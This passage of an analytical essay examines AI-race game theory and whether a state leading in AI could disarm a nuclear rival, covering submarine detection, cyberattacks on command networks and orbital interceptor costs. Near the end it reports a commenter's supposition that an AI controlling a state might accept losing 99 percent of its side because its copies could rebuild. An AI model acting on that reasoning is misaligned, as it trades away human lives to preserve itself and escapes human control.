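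*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) contrasts most sharply with Tan. It models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Once the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

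The disaster is shared, as in Tan's race, but here a higher risk favours restraint. If the effective rate of disaster is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown. Above (1 − g)α, it no longer makes sense for both firms to race regardless of what happens. Between these values, either racing or restraint can be stable. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The leading firm determines how far AI is ahead of safety, so it can reduce the danger by slowing down even if its rival does not.

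Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. But their model is a poor fit for a competition that could give one side a decisive advantage. In the model, a firm that falls behind earns less, but it can always speed up again and catch a leader that slows down. States in a race for superintelligence may not expect to get that chance.

RAND's more recent model gives less reason to expect restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a single round between the United States and China, in which each does best by sabotaging the other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Adding AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation could emerge once the model includes existential and systemic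 risks that accumulate over time.

Tan's model therefore differs from the models that allow restraint in how holding back affects the risk of disaster. If a state can lower that risk, alone or together with its rival, a worse potential disaster gives it more reason to be careful. If the rival will deploy anyway and the danger is the same whoever deploys, the size of the disaster doesn't affect the state's choice. Those two assumptions seem reasonable in the last weeks of a race between equals who don't trust each other. They are much harder to defend years earlier, when governments can still observe and respond to each other's choices.

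But the risk of an accident deters only a government that fears one. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a state convinced that its AI is safe would put c close to zero, and only a rival's response would hold it back. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes such a response. Two countries agree to pause, and either may cheat by developing AI in secret. The other restarts its own program if it finds out in time. If it finds out too late, the cheat has already won, and the model allows no punishment afterwards.

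Even so, the threat to restart the race can deter cheating. In Gan's example, continued cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. A 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter it, even though an attempted breakout would still succeed 68 percent of the time. The calculation uses the formula from the illustrative model, with punishment certain after failure and impossible after success.

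Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, and the result depends largely on the modest prize. If a successful breakout were worth 10 and the other values stayed the same, the chance of detection would have to be about 83 percent. The threat also needs time to work. In the example, a follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating after two years needs less than six months. Deterrence remains technically possible at that point, but the monitoring it requires costs more than either country gains from the agreement.

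## Whether an AI leader could prevent nuclear retaliation

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that what a state would gain by winning the AI race depends on whether its rivals could still destroy its cities afterwards. If the United States lost the race but kept a working arsenal, it could still defend its own territory. But it could no longer police the world, because nobody would believe a threat of nuclear war over, say, Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. If the winner could disable every other arsenal, it would be the only nuclear power left and could demand tribute or annex what it liked. Goldstein and Salib don't claim to know which outcome is more likely. They think the most common mistake about AI is to underestimate what it could change, and the second most common is to imagine that it could do anything.

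Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani described three ways a leader in AI could try to prevent a second strike, in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and again in an 80,000 Hours interview published in March 2026. The leader could find and destroy the rival's weapons, disrupt the communications that carry the order to fire, or intercept the missiles after launch. These methods support one another. If a rival has 300 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95 percent of them, 15 remain, and a missile defence that would be hopeless against 300 might cope with 15. No one method therefore has to be perfect, but together they have to work very well, since a single warhead over a large city could kill a million people.

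### Finding and destroying the weapons

Silos are the easiest targets because their locations are known, but an attacker must score an almost direct hit before the missile inside can launch. In June 2026 Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argued in AI Frontiers that better accuracy would also let an attacker use much smaller warheads, so that a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. The lower death toll might make a government more willing to try a strike, even though it would not make the strike more likely to work.

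Submarines are much harder to find. The oceans are vast, seawater blocks radar, and builders design modern submarines to be quieter than the water around them. Winter-Levy says they are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help an attacker find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, which can sometimes pick up the wake of a moving submarine. Pimpale concedes that satellites would provide only glimpses. To follow submarines continuously, an attacker would also need underwater drones, which don't yet operate well on their own.

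Navies can make their submarines harder to find by jamming sensors, guarding the waters where the submarines patrol, or playing recordings of a submarine to create false targets. James Fearon's chapter for Perry World House and RAND, which RAND published in September 2025, relays a more unusual idea. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move theirs into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Tom Stefanick, whose recent study of the subject Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for the next 20 years and beyond. He bases this forecast on a series of moves and countermoves, so it depends on the assumption that both navies have time to make them.

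For some years during the Cold War, the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate was weaker than most people believed. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Moscow was slow to adapt. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* cites a secret American assessment from 1983, which found that, on generous assumptions, a new missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Even so, the United States could never expect to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal, and it did not try.

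Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which crews can hide in tunnels or under bridges and move at night or under cloud cover. AI probably helps an attacker more here than at sea. The United States already collects more imagery than its analysts can examine, and machine learning sorts images well. Winter-Levy thinks machine learning could make the area an attacker has to search and bombard orders of magnitude smaller. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, suggests that drones could add continuous surveillance.

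However, these countermeasures are cheap. Lalwani cites a study by Thomas MacDonald, now at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, that describes how a state under surveillance could cover roads with netting, build decoy vehicles, or attack satellites in a crisis to open gaps in their coverage. Most of this requires no advanced AI, so a state that is years behind in AI could still do it.

An attacker has to overcome all these difficulties at once. If it has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, its chance of destroying all of them is only 37 percent. To be 95 percent sure of getting them all, it would need a success rate of about 99.95 percent against each one. The chances would not really be independent, because a decoy that fooled a sensor in one place would probably fool it elsewhere. Complete success and large-scale failure would therefore both be more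 likely than they would be if the chances were independent, and the attacker could not easily tell beforehand which to expect.

Fearon stresses that a disarming strike cannot be rehearsed, unlike a national air traffic system, which is also very complicated but which engineers can test and correct while it runs. AI could produce better simulations of the strike, but they would rest on assumptions about the rival's hiding places and decoys, and nobody could check whether they were better than the old ones. Edward Geist of RAND goes further and argues that combining sensor data well enough to find the hidden weapons may be computationally intractable, however good the computer. Winter-Levy is not sure about that. Geist's other argument, that AI can help the side that is hiding as well as the side that is searching, is easier to accept. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military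 Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes his description of AI as a possible "fog of war machine".

Pimpale has a good reply to part of this, which is that most weapons are not hidden in peacetime. Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, their bombers at airfields, and most of their submarines in port. Pimpale thinks a surprise attack would have to find only a handful of submarines, and the rest of the problem would be hitting known locations quickly enough. This makes the search much smaller than Fearon's account implies.

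Preventing retaliation also depends on the rival not taking extra precautions. A government that saw a competitor deploying large numbers of surveillance satellites and interceptors could keep more submarines at sea and more missile trucks on the road. That would be expensive and would raise the risk of accidents, but it needs no new technology. Pimpale considers hiding the preparations, for instance by disguising a weapons constellation as a civilian one, but acknowledges that one successful spy could ruin the plan. Better analysis of data the attacker already collects is easier to conceal, since it involves no visible construction.

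### Disrupting command and communications

A second strike also depends on somebody receiving an order to launch it. In the United States, the network that detects attacks, informs leaders and transmits their orders consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command aircraft and bunkers. Some states have bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit even if an AI located them precisely.

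AI could matter most in cyberattacks, which are also the area outsiders know least about. Nuclear command networks almost certainly have flaws. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to break into a launch-on-warning system outright, but points to Anthropic's Mythos, an AI model that has found software vulnerabilities. An attacker might use such flaws to confuse operators or slow them down. Winter-Levy agrees that delay could help an attacker hunting submarines and mobile launchers at the same time.

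The simplest protection is air-gapping, which means keeping important equipment disconnected from other networks. Fearon expects states to do this more rigorously as the danger grows, and to protect radio messages with encryption and random code tables printed on paper. Goldstein and Salib note that the weapons themselves are not networked and that their basic technology is decades old. States can also run several communication systems on different frequencies with different software, so that one flaw does not disable them all. They can use their own AI to look for flaws before a rival finds them, although a state with weaker AI would presumably find fewer.

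Attackers would also have trouble testing their malware. They could not try it on the real network, because the victim might mistake the test for the start of a war, so they would have to practise on a copy built from what they knew about some of the most secret systems in the world. Detection is another risk, because malware usually needs lasting access to its target and is more likely to be found the longer it stays there.

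Interfering with warning systems could also backfire. In 1983 a Soviet system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong. Another officer might have believed it. An attacker that corrupts its rival's warning data cannot be sure whether the people reading it will hesitate or fire.

Cutting off the leaders would not necessarily prevent retaliation either, since some states have arranged to retaliate even if their leaders are dead. A government that worries about losing contact with its forces can also let lower-ranking commanders launch on their own authority. Goldstein and Salib expect that the United States would consider this if the president, who alone can now order a launch, became too easy to kill. They consider such measures extraordinarily dangerous because of the increased risk of an accidental or unauthorised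 launch.

### Intercepting what is launched

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) burns its engines for three to five minutes, during the boost phase. Its warheads then coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes and fall through the atmosphere in less than a minute. Defenders can attack at any stage, but each has its own difficulty.

In space, a light decoy travels the same path as a heavy warhead, and engineers have not solved the problem of telling them apart. As warheads descend, defenders have time to protect only a small area. A missile whose engines are still burning is bright and slow and has not yet released decoys, but an interceptor has to be close by when the missile takes off. For launch sites deep inside a large country, that means keeping interceptors in orbit overhead.

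The United States has spent about $400 billion on missile defence over more than 65 years. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) concluded that no system developed so far had been shown to work against a realistic ICBM attack, and that American capabilities would probably stay low for the next 15 years. The study considered only a North Korean attack with at most ten missiles launched together, not the larger and more sophisticated forces of Russia and China. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reported that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disputed the study's first edition.

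The United States is trying again to build a national missile defence, Golden Dome, which would include interceptors in orbit. In May 2025 President Trump said it would cost $175 billion and be operational before the end of his term, according to Science News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle*. Winter-Levy puts the cost of the plans under discussion at about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and says the system might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's.

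AI could predict a missile's path more accurately, shorten the decision to fire and help sort warheads from decoys. Sorting them would require reliable data about a rival's decoys, and Winter-Levy points out that the rival can stage its missile tests to mislead observers. A government facing a perfect missile defence could also deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross oceans, although the *Texas National Security Review* article notes some controversy over whether it exists in usable form. Fearon observes that governments fail to keep drugs out despite great efforts, asks why small nuclear devices would be different, and seems to doubt that AI could catch every smuggler.

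### The cost-exchange argument

In AI Frontiers, Pimpale accepts that these obstacles are real but thinks they have lasted because overcoming them costs too much. The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends to neutralise an extra weapon with what the other side spends to build it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side with the missiles wins any spending contest. Now suppose AI does most of the leader's engineering and an interceptor costs $100,000, while the rival, without comparable AI, still pays $1 million for a missile. The leader can then afford to build more interceptors than the rival can build missiles.

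The example assumes a larger fall in price than the forecast it illustrates. Pimpale predicts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, but an interceptor that falls from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold fall would bring it to $1 million, the same price as the missile. The rival would then lose its cost advantage, but would regain it if the leader had to fire two interceptors at each missile.

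Even a tenfold fall in costs is ambitious. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales, and 31 to 51 percent on building and launching. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the cost of building and launching would also have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths.

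Pimpale argues that costs might fall by a factor of ten because much of what a company pays for parts covers another company's design and testing. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its hardware may cost only a few thousand. Military products also cost more because they require extra paperwork and staff with security clearances. These savings are plausible, and the forecast does not count any from better robots. But they would have to reach nearly every part of the supply chain to add up to a factor of ten.

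A bigger problem is that the example matches one interceptor to one missile. Pimpale's longer study relies partly on cheap ground-based interceptors, but also on about 100,000 in orbit. Stopping each missile takes many orbital interceptors, because they circle the Earth about every hour and a half and nearly all of them are out of position at any moment.

A figure for this circulates in the debate. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay on AI and nuclear deterrence, puts it at more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18, an ICBM that burns solid fuel. The number comes from the American Physical Society study, which gives these estimates:

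| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed if they fire automatically | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 |
| Four Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The number 1,600 appears twice in the study, and the study's picture of a constellation of 1,600 shows the defence against four of the older, slower missiles. The essay uses the right one of the two but leaves out that it is a minimum for a system that fires with no time for a human decision. The estimate also assumes that every interceptor works, that North Korea uses no countermeasures, and that the system does not try to protect Alaska or the northernmost large cities.

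A rough calculation shows where such numbers come from. An interceptor that flies at speed *v* and has *t* seconds before the missile's engines stop can reach targets within a distance *r* = *vt*. If interceptors are spread evenly around an Earth of radius *R*, the share within reach of a given missile is about

r² / 4R²

The study assumes interceptors that fly at 4 kilometres per second. Against the Hwasong-18, they could be fired 45 seconds after the missile's launch and would have to reach it by 165 seconds, so they would have 120 seconds to travel up to 480 kilometres. About one in 700 orbiting interceptors would be close enough. The study's figure for the number needed per missile is higher because interceptors take time to accelerate and the constellation must never leave a gap. The area an interceptor can cover grows with the square of its reach, so halving the time available roughly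 quadruples the number needed.

These numbers give a very different cost-exchange ratio. The study puts the price of an additional ICBM at about $20 million, much more than the $1 million in Pimpale's example. Each Hwasong-18 that North Korea added to a simultaneous launch would require another 1,600 interceptors. Even after the hundredfold fall in price to $100,000 each, these would cost the leader $160 million, eight times what North Korea would pay for the missile. For the leader to break even, each interceptor would have to cost $12,500, about an eighth of what a star tracker can cost now. Against the slower Hwasong-15, the leader would pay twice as much as North Korea.

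Current prices are nowhere near that. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, found that the lowest estimate for a space-based interceptor is about $1.3 million, which they think nobody is likely to achieve. The contractor Booz Allen Hamilton's proposal works out at nearly $12 million each, including development. The part that hits the missile would weigh about 95 kilograms with its fuel, and launching that alone would cost about $400,000 at SpaceX's current price. Launches may become much cheaper, and the American Physical Society study cites Elon Musk's prediction of $20 per kilogram for SpaceX's Starship. But satellites in such low orbits last about five years, so the leader would have to replace about a fifth of the constellation every year for as long as it wanted protection.

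The rival can also make interception harder at little cost. Richard Garwin, a physicist who criticised an earlier American plan for orbiting interceptors in 1990, estimated that a missile only 5 percent heavier could finish burning in 100 seconds. By the rough formula above, stopping such a missile would require about five times as many interceptors as stopping the Hwasong-18. A rival could also shoot at the orbiting interceptors. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 American study in which small ground-launched weapons had a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended interceptors in orbit, though existing anti-satellite weapons probably cost much more than the ones in that study.

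Two points support Pimpale's case. First, the figures describe missiles launched together from one area, and the same constellation could also stop others launched from far away, or from the same place a few minutes later. Second, and more importantly, the interceptors in this plan only have to stop the missiles that the first strike missed. By the American Physical Society study's method, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 missiles like the Hwasong-18 launched together, or fewer than 30 if the system allowed half a minute to decide. That is far too few to stop a full Russian or Chinese attack, but it might be enough to stop the missiles that survived a first strike, if nearly everything else had gone right.

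### China, Russia and smaller nuclear powers

Pimpale believes that only the United States and China could plausibly attempt to use AI to prevent nuclear retaliation, and treats Russia purely as a target because it has almost no AI industry. Russia and China, the two largest potential targets of an American attempt, are protected by different things.

China has fewer weapons than Russia, about 600 warheads according to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, and its forces are less varied, but it is building up quickly. The three large silo fields that analysts discovered in 2021 contain about 320 silos. Stein and colleagues estimate that defending against missiles from the densest field would take at least several thousand interceptors on the most optimistic assumptions and tens of thousands on less optimistic ones. The Washington Times (2025) reported a US Defense Intelligence Agency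 forecast that China would have as many as 4,000 hypersonic missiles by 2035, up from 600. These missiles are harder to intercept because they manoeuvre in flight, though many may not carry nuclear warheads. China also has its own advanced AI, which the forum essay describes as the country's most important protection because China could use it to improve its second strike while the United States was still working out how to defeat the existing one.

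Russia's arsenal is larger and more diverse, but Russia would have to rely on foreign or openly available AI to protect it, and Pimpale expects such models to be several years behind the best. Russia's heaviest missiles also burn slowly, which gives interceptors more time to reach them. Stein and colleagues calculate that a constellation aimed at its new Sarmat missile might cost only about $4 billion to deploy, even with two interceptors for each missile. That price is misleading because the calculation counts an interception as a success at any time before the missile releases its last warhead. Each Sarmat carries perhaps ten warheads, so a late interception would miss most of them. According to the essay, Russia's position would decay slowly as its economy and conventional forces became obsolete. Its nuclear weapons would give it time, but it could do little with that time without AI of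 its own.

Smaller arsenals look much easier to defeat. The Korea Daily's *North Korea could possess 50 ICBMs by 2035, U.S. intelligence warns* puts the country's current number of ICBMs below ten. If North Korea had 50 missiles like the Hwasong-18 and launched them together, the American Physical Society study's method implies that the United States would need 80,000 interceptors in orbit, nearly eight times the number of SpaceX's Starlink satellites. But if a surprise attack first destroyed 45 of the missiles, 8,000 interceptors would be enough to stop the other five, provided the interceptors fired automatically and all of them worked. A small nuclear power's safety therefore depends heavily on how well it hides its missiles.

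Britain has put all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so a breakthrough in submarine detection could threaten its entire ability to retaliate without exposing Russian and Chinese missiles carried on trucks. But small arsenals can still protect larger allies. If China led in AI and wanted to disarm the United States, it would also have to consider British and French missiles, though Pimpale finds it very unclear whether either country would fire them on America's behalf.

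### What the two sides disagree about

Neither side thinks any state could safely disarm a major nuclear power today. Pimpale calls current missile defences grossly inadequate and agrees that retaliation is usually easier to preserve than to prevent. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against an arsenal that remained unchanged.

Pimpale, Fearon, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani disagree mainly about what has kept nuclear deterrence intact. Pimpale attributes it to the expense of defeating a nuclear arsenal. If finding submarines takes a fleet of drones and stopping missiles takes 100,000 interceptors, then a state whose AI does the engineering cheaply can eventually buy both. Fearon, and largely Winter-Levy and Lalwani, attribute it to doubt about whether a first strike would succeed. More satellites and interceptors would reduce an AI leader's doubt, but only a full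 trial against the real arsenal would settle it, and the leader could not run one.

The cost figures support Fearon's side more than participants in the debate usually acknowledge. Pimpale's price example depends on a fall ten times larger than the same article predicts, and even then orbital interceptors would not be cost-effective against fast-burning missiles. The case that an attack could succeed is strongest for a surprise strike on a small or badly hidden arsenal, where interception plays a small part. Fearon's argument is strongest against a premeditated attack by a cautious government, but Fearon worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

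They also disagree about speed. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI could build what it needed to prevent retaliation in two to five years, and would answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could devise the next. Fearon and Winter-Levy doubt that factories, armed forces and governments can move at the pace of the AI that advises them, and they think most of the rival's responses are simple enough for it to keep up.

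Pimpale raises the possibility that the leader might never launch the attack, but instead build its satellites and interceptors in public and let the rival conclude that resistance was hopeless. Fearon's argument about untested operations does not fully answer this. The rival would have to judge whether its missiles could get through, and it could not rehearse that either. But a rival that was unsure could still threaten retaliation, so the outcome would depend on how much risk of losing a few cities the leader would accept.

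## How much retaliation a winner could accept

A state that leads in AI needs only enough protection against nuclear retaliation to make an attack seem worth the losses it expects. That judgment depends on its government as well as its technology.

### What near-perfect protection means

Stopping 95 percent of a rival's 300 warheads, as in the earlier example, would still let 15 through. Suppose the leader has the same independent chance of stopping each warhead, whether before or after launch. If that chance is 99 percent, three warheads get through on average, and the chance that none does is only about 5 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of stopping all 300, the leader needs about a 99.98 percent chance of stopping each one.

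That last figure applies to a government that will accept no losses. The table shows what other governments would need for a 95 percent chance of staying within their limit.

| Most warheads the government would accept | Effectiveness needed against each warhead |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.98% |
| 2 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 97.9% |
| 20 | 95.3% |

A government that would accept being hit by two retaliatory warheads can tolerate a failure rate about 16 times as high as a government that would accept none. For a government that would accept ten, the rate can be about 120 times as high. An attack could therefore look feasible to a new leader who would accept more retaliation, even if the weapons had not improved.

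The number of warheads that get through also depends on the size of the rival's arsenal. A defence that stops 99 percent of warheads lets through three out of 300 but 100 out of 10,000. Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel (1986) estimated in *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* that 100 one-megaton warheads exploding over the centres of the largest American urban areas could kill up to 56 million people. They concluded that even a 99 percent effective defence might not save the United States from catastrophe in a war with the Soviet Union.

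In practice, failures would come in groups. Suppose the rival keeps its 300 warheads on ten submarines, 30 on each, and the leader has a 99 percent chance of destroying each submarine before it can fire. The average number of warheads that get through is still three, but the chance that none do rises from 5 percent to about 90 percent. In the remaining 10 percent of cases, the damage would be much worse than before, because each surviving submarine could fire 30 warheads. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine could carry as many as 200, though many carry far fewer.

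A shared flaw can have an even larger effect. An attack with a 95% chance of stopping all 300 of a rival's warheads, and a 5% chance of stopping none because the rival has found out about it, also lets through 15 warheads on average. But a government that could accept being hit by 15 might still refuse a 5% chance of being hit by 300, so the average is a poor guide to whether it would attack.

### Whether a few warheads deter as well as many

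McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that real political leaders would consider it a catastrophic blunder to make a decision that brought "even one hydrogen bomb on one city" of their own country. Glaser and Fetter (2016), who quote him, agree that American leaders would avoid almost any action they expected to lead to the loss of one of their cities. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz went further, arguing in a passage quoted in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* that even a low probability of a highly destructive attack is enough to deter. Preble and Ruiz (2026) apply this view to current American policy in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, arguing that a state needs a force that can survive an attack and do unacceptable damage in return, and that anything more provokes countermeasures without making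 the state safer.

The opposing school starts from the fact that nuclear wars could differ enormously in size. The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* recounts that Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, included a table of "Tragic But Distinguishable Postwar States" in a 1960 book, with deaths starting at two million. Losing two cities would be a national disaster, but the country would probably recover, whereas it might not recover from losing twenty. On this view, a government that can reduce its losses from twenty cities to two has gained something valuable, and its rivals have to take that into account.

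Suppose a government values winning a dispute as much as it values one of its cities. Going by expected losses alone, it would accept up to a 5 percent risk of a war that cost it twenty cities, or up to a 50 percent risk of one that cost it two. If it would lose two cities and its rival, which values the dispute equally, would lose twenty, the rival should give way first, even if neither side wants a war.

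In an exchange of letters (Green, Long and colleagues, 2017), Brendan Green and Austin Long make this kind of argument about the United States and China. They add that the protection need not be certain to work, as long as China believes that some chance of limiting the damage would make the United States more willing to take risks. In the same exchange, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig disputes that damage limitation stops mattering below some threshold, since a president would want to save as much of the country as possible.

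It is hard to say where such a threshold might lie. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, defined assured destruction as the ability to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. American analysts estimated that this would take 200 one-megaton warheads. Glaser and Fetter explain that the standard largely reflected diminishing returns, because more warheads would have destroyed little more. It was not an estimate of what Soviet leaders would tolerate. According to later calculations that included fires, only 40 such warheads could kill a fifth of the American population.

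Glaser and Fetter instead use a range, from ten medium-sized warheads on ten cities up to those 40 megatons. Ten such warheads on the ten largest American cities would effectively end economic activity in metropolitan areas that produce more than a third of the country's output. Glaser and Fetter reply to Kroenig that saving lives in a ruined country would still be worth something, but much less than in a working one. They also think that pursuing damage limitation would make war with China more likely, and that this would outweigh the benefit.

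The two schools disagree less when few warheads are involved. In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25* (Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Kroenig's book on nuclear superiority, Glaser accepts that one warhead does much less damage than ten, and that being able to stop most of a small North Korean force would improve the American bargaining position. He thinks the differences in damage become illusory once tens or hundreds of warheads land on cities and infrastructure. A state with a large AI lead would try to reduce the retaliation it faces to the range where both schools think the number of warheads matters.

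However, a better bargaining position does not free a government to attack. Glaser and Fetter distinguish between attacking in peacetime and attacking when an enemy seems about to launch. A government at peace compares an attack, and the retaliation it might bring, with leaving things as they are. A government that believes an enemy is about to launch compares the enemy's possible first strike with the certain but perhaps smaller retaliation that would follow its own attack. The second government may prefer losing two cities to losing twenty, but the first has a strong reason not to attack because it can keep all its cities by doing nothing.

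Glaser and Fetter criticise an American defense secretary for missing this distinction. The secretary had told President Johnson that the Soviet Union would lose its deterrent if the United States could reduce its own deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. Glaser and Fetter ask what an American leader would do at the risk of 10 to 40 million deaths but not at the risk of 120 million. This is a good objection for most disputes, but it is weaker for a bid for superintelligence, because a government would value a permanent decisive advantage far more than anything it could win in an ordinary crisis.

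Evidence from past crises does not settle how much superiority helps. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev describe two articles from January 2013 that reached opposite conclusions. Kroenig found that states with larger arsenals were more likely to win crises, while Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that superiority did not help. Preble and Ruiz doubt that crises are similar enough to treat as data points, because their outcomes depended so heavily on particular leaders and on accidents.

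*The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* offers a possible explanation for the disagreement. It finds that superiority is associated with victory when two arsenals are similar in size, but gives no advantage when they are very unequal. A much weaker state usually gives in before a crisis begins, unless giving in would threaten its existence, so the crises that do occur are those in which the weaker side is ready to run large risks. A rival that expected an AI leader to subjugate it would be ready to run such risks. In the example above, a rival that valued the dispute as much as ten of its cities would also accept a 50 percent risk of losing twenty, and the leader's advantage would disappear.

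### Decisive and nearly costless advantage

A leader that could certainly defeat its rival but expected three warheads to land on its cities would have a decisive advantage in Delaney's sense. It would not have an overwhelming advantage, which would let it win with almost no losses.

American planners once thought the United States could win a nuclear war, though with heavy losses. A government study summarised by the National Security Archive estimated that a nuclear exchange would kill 196 million people in the Soviet bloc and virtually eliminate the Soviet Union as a world power. It concluded that the balance of strength afterwards would favour the United States. This confidence faded during the 1960s as the Soviet Union became able to do more damage in return.

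Delaney thinks that even without nuclear retaliation, disempowering China might not be worth it for the United States. A confrontation would divert resources from very rapid economic growth at home and end profitable trade. That growth is also a reason to wait. If the leader is pulling further ahead every month, a victory that would mean losing three cities this year might mean losing none in two years. A threat of retaliation could then delay an attack without preventing it, unless the rival used the time to restore its forces.

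Waiting is attractive only if the leader expects to stay ahead. A government that thinks its lead is temporary has to choose between winning now with serious losses and possibly not winning later. A few surviving warheads would be less likely to deter it.

### Who would accept a costly victory

In the comments below *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author uses the "size" of a decisive advantage to mean how far ahead a particular leadership must be before it is willing to strike. Leaders need a smaller lead if they care mainly about the distant future or could easily rebuild, and a larger one if they value what they already have, including their citizens' lives. The author expects a democratic United States to attack China only if it were almost certain to avoid a catastrophic response, and an authoritarian government to have fewer qualms.

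The part about democracies is plausible. Delaney notes that gaining a decisive advantage is not a high priority for the American public, while avoiding nuclear war is, or would be if people thought about it more. But voters could not easily stop a secret attack, and elected leaders have ordered the bombing of cities before.

The claim about autocracies is harder to judge. In 1957 Mao Zedong told communist leaders in Moscow that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would survive and the world would become socialist. China then kept a small nuclear force for decades, which does not suggest it was eager to act on such talk. Autocrats may care less than elected leaders about losing a provincial city, but they care about staying in power, and a rival with ten surviving warheads could aim them at the capital and the army's headquarters. Kahn thought leaders might hold back for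 another reason. In *Herman Kahn* (John Wohlstetter, 2010), a collection of excerpts from his work, he suspects that most governments would avoid killing civilians even if they had no military reason to spare them, since almost nobody wants to be remembered for mass killing.

Automation could increase the retaliation a winner would accept. One commenter on the essay argues that AI infrastructure could be spread widely and that copies could replace any AI systems destroyed in an attack. An AI in control of a state might accept losing 99 percent of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because the surviving 1 percent could rebuild. The essay's author sees a related danger with human rulers. Once machines do the work, a government no longer needs its citizens to run the economy, so it loses a practical reason to protect them.

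This is a serious worry about a fully automated economy, but it does not describe the present one. Backing up software is easy, but running it takes chips, electricity and data centres, and a destroyed chip factory can take years to replace. Delaney says that computing power is very centralised today, and that a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage power grids and electronics across a continent and set AI development back by years. For a state whose advantage rests on AI, two or three such explosions might be worse than losing a city, because they could destroy that advantage. A leadership that wanted to absorb retaliation would first have to disperse its chip production and power supply, and its rivals could probably see this happening.

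### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949. It did not use them to dominate the Soviet Union or to stop it from building its own. According to Winter-Levy, American leaders held back for political reasons. They thought the public would not tolerate a preemptive strike, and they did not want to fight another war or look like the aggressor.

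The American nuclear monopoly was also much weaker than it sounds. Declassified figures put the stockpile at nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. A crew of about 40 needed roughly two days to assemble each one, and in 1948 only about 30 aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers assessed a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. It also thought Soviet troops could still advance into Western Europe.

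The Soviet Union had recently survived losses on that scale. Kahn noted that it lost a third of its wealth in the Second World War and rebuilt within six years. For most of its nuclear monopoly, the United States could not have devastated Soviet targets "almost at will", although the introduction to Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* in a 1959 Air Force magazine recalled that it could. In Delaney's terms, the United States did not have a decisive advantage, let alone an overwhelming one.

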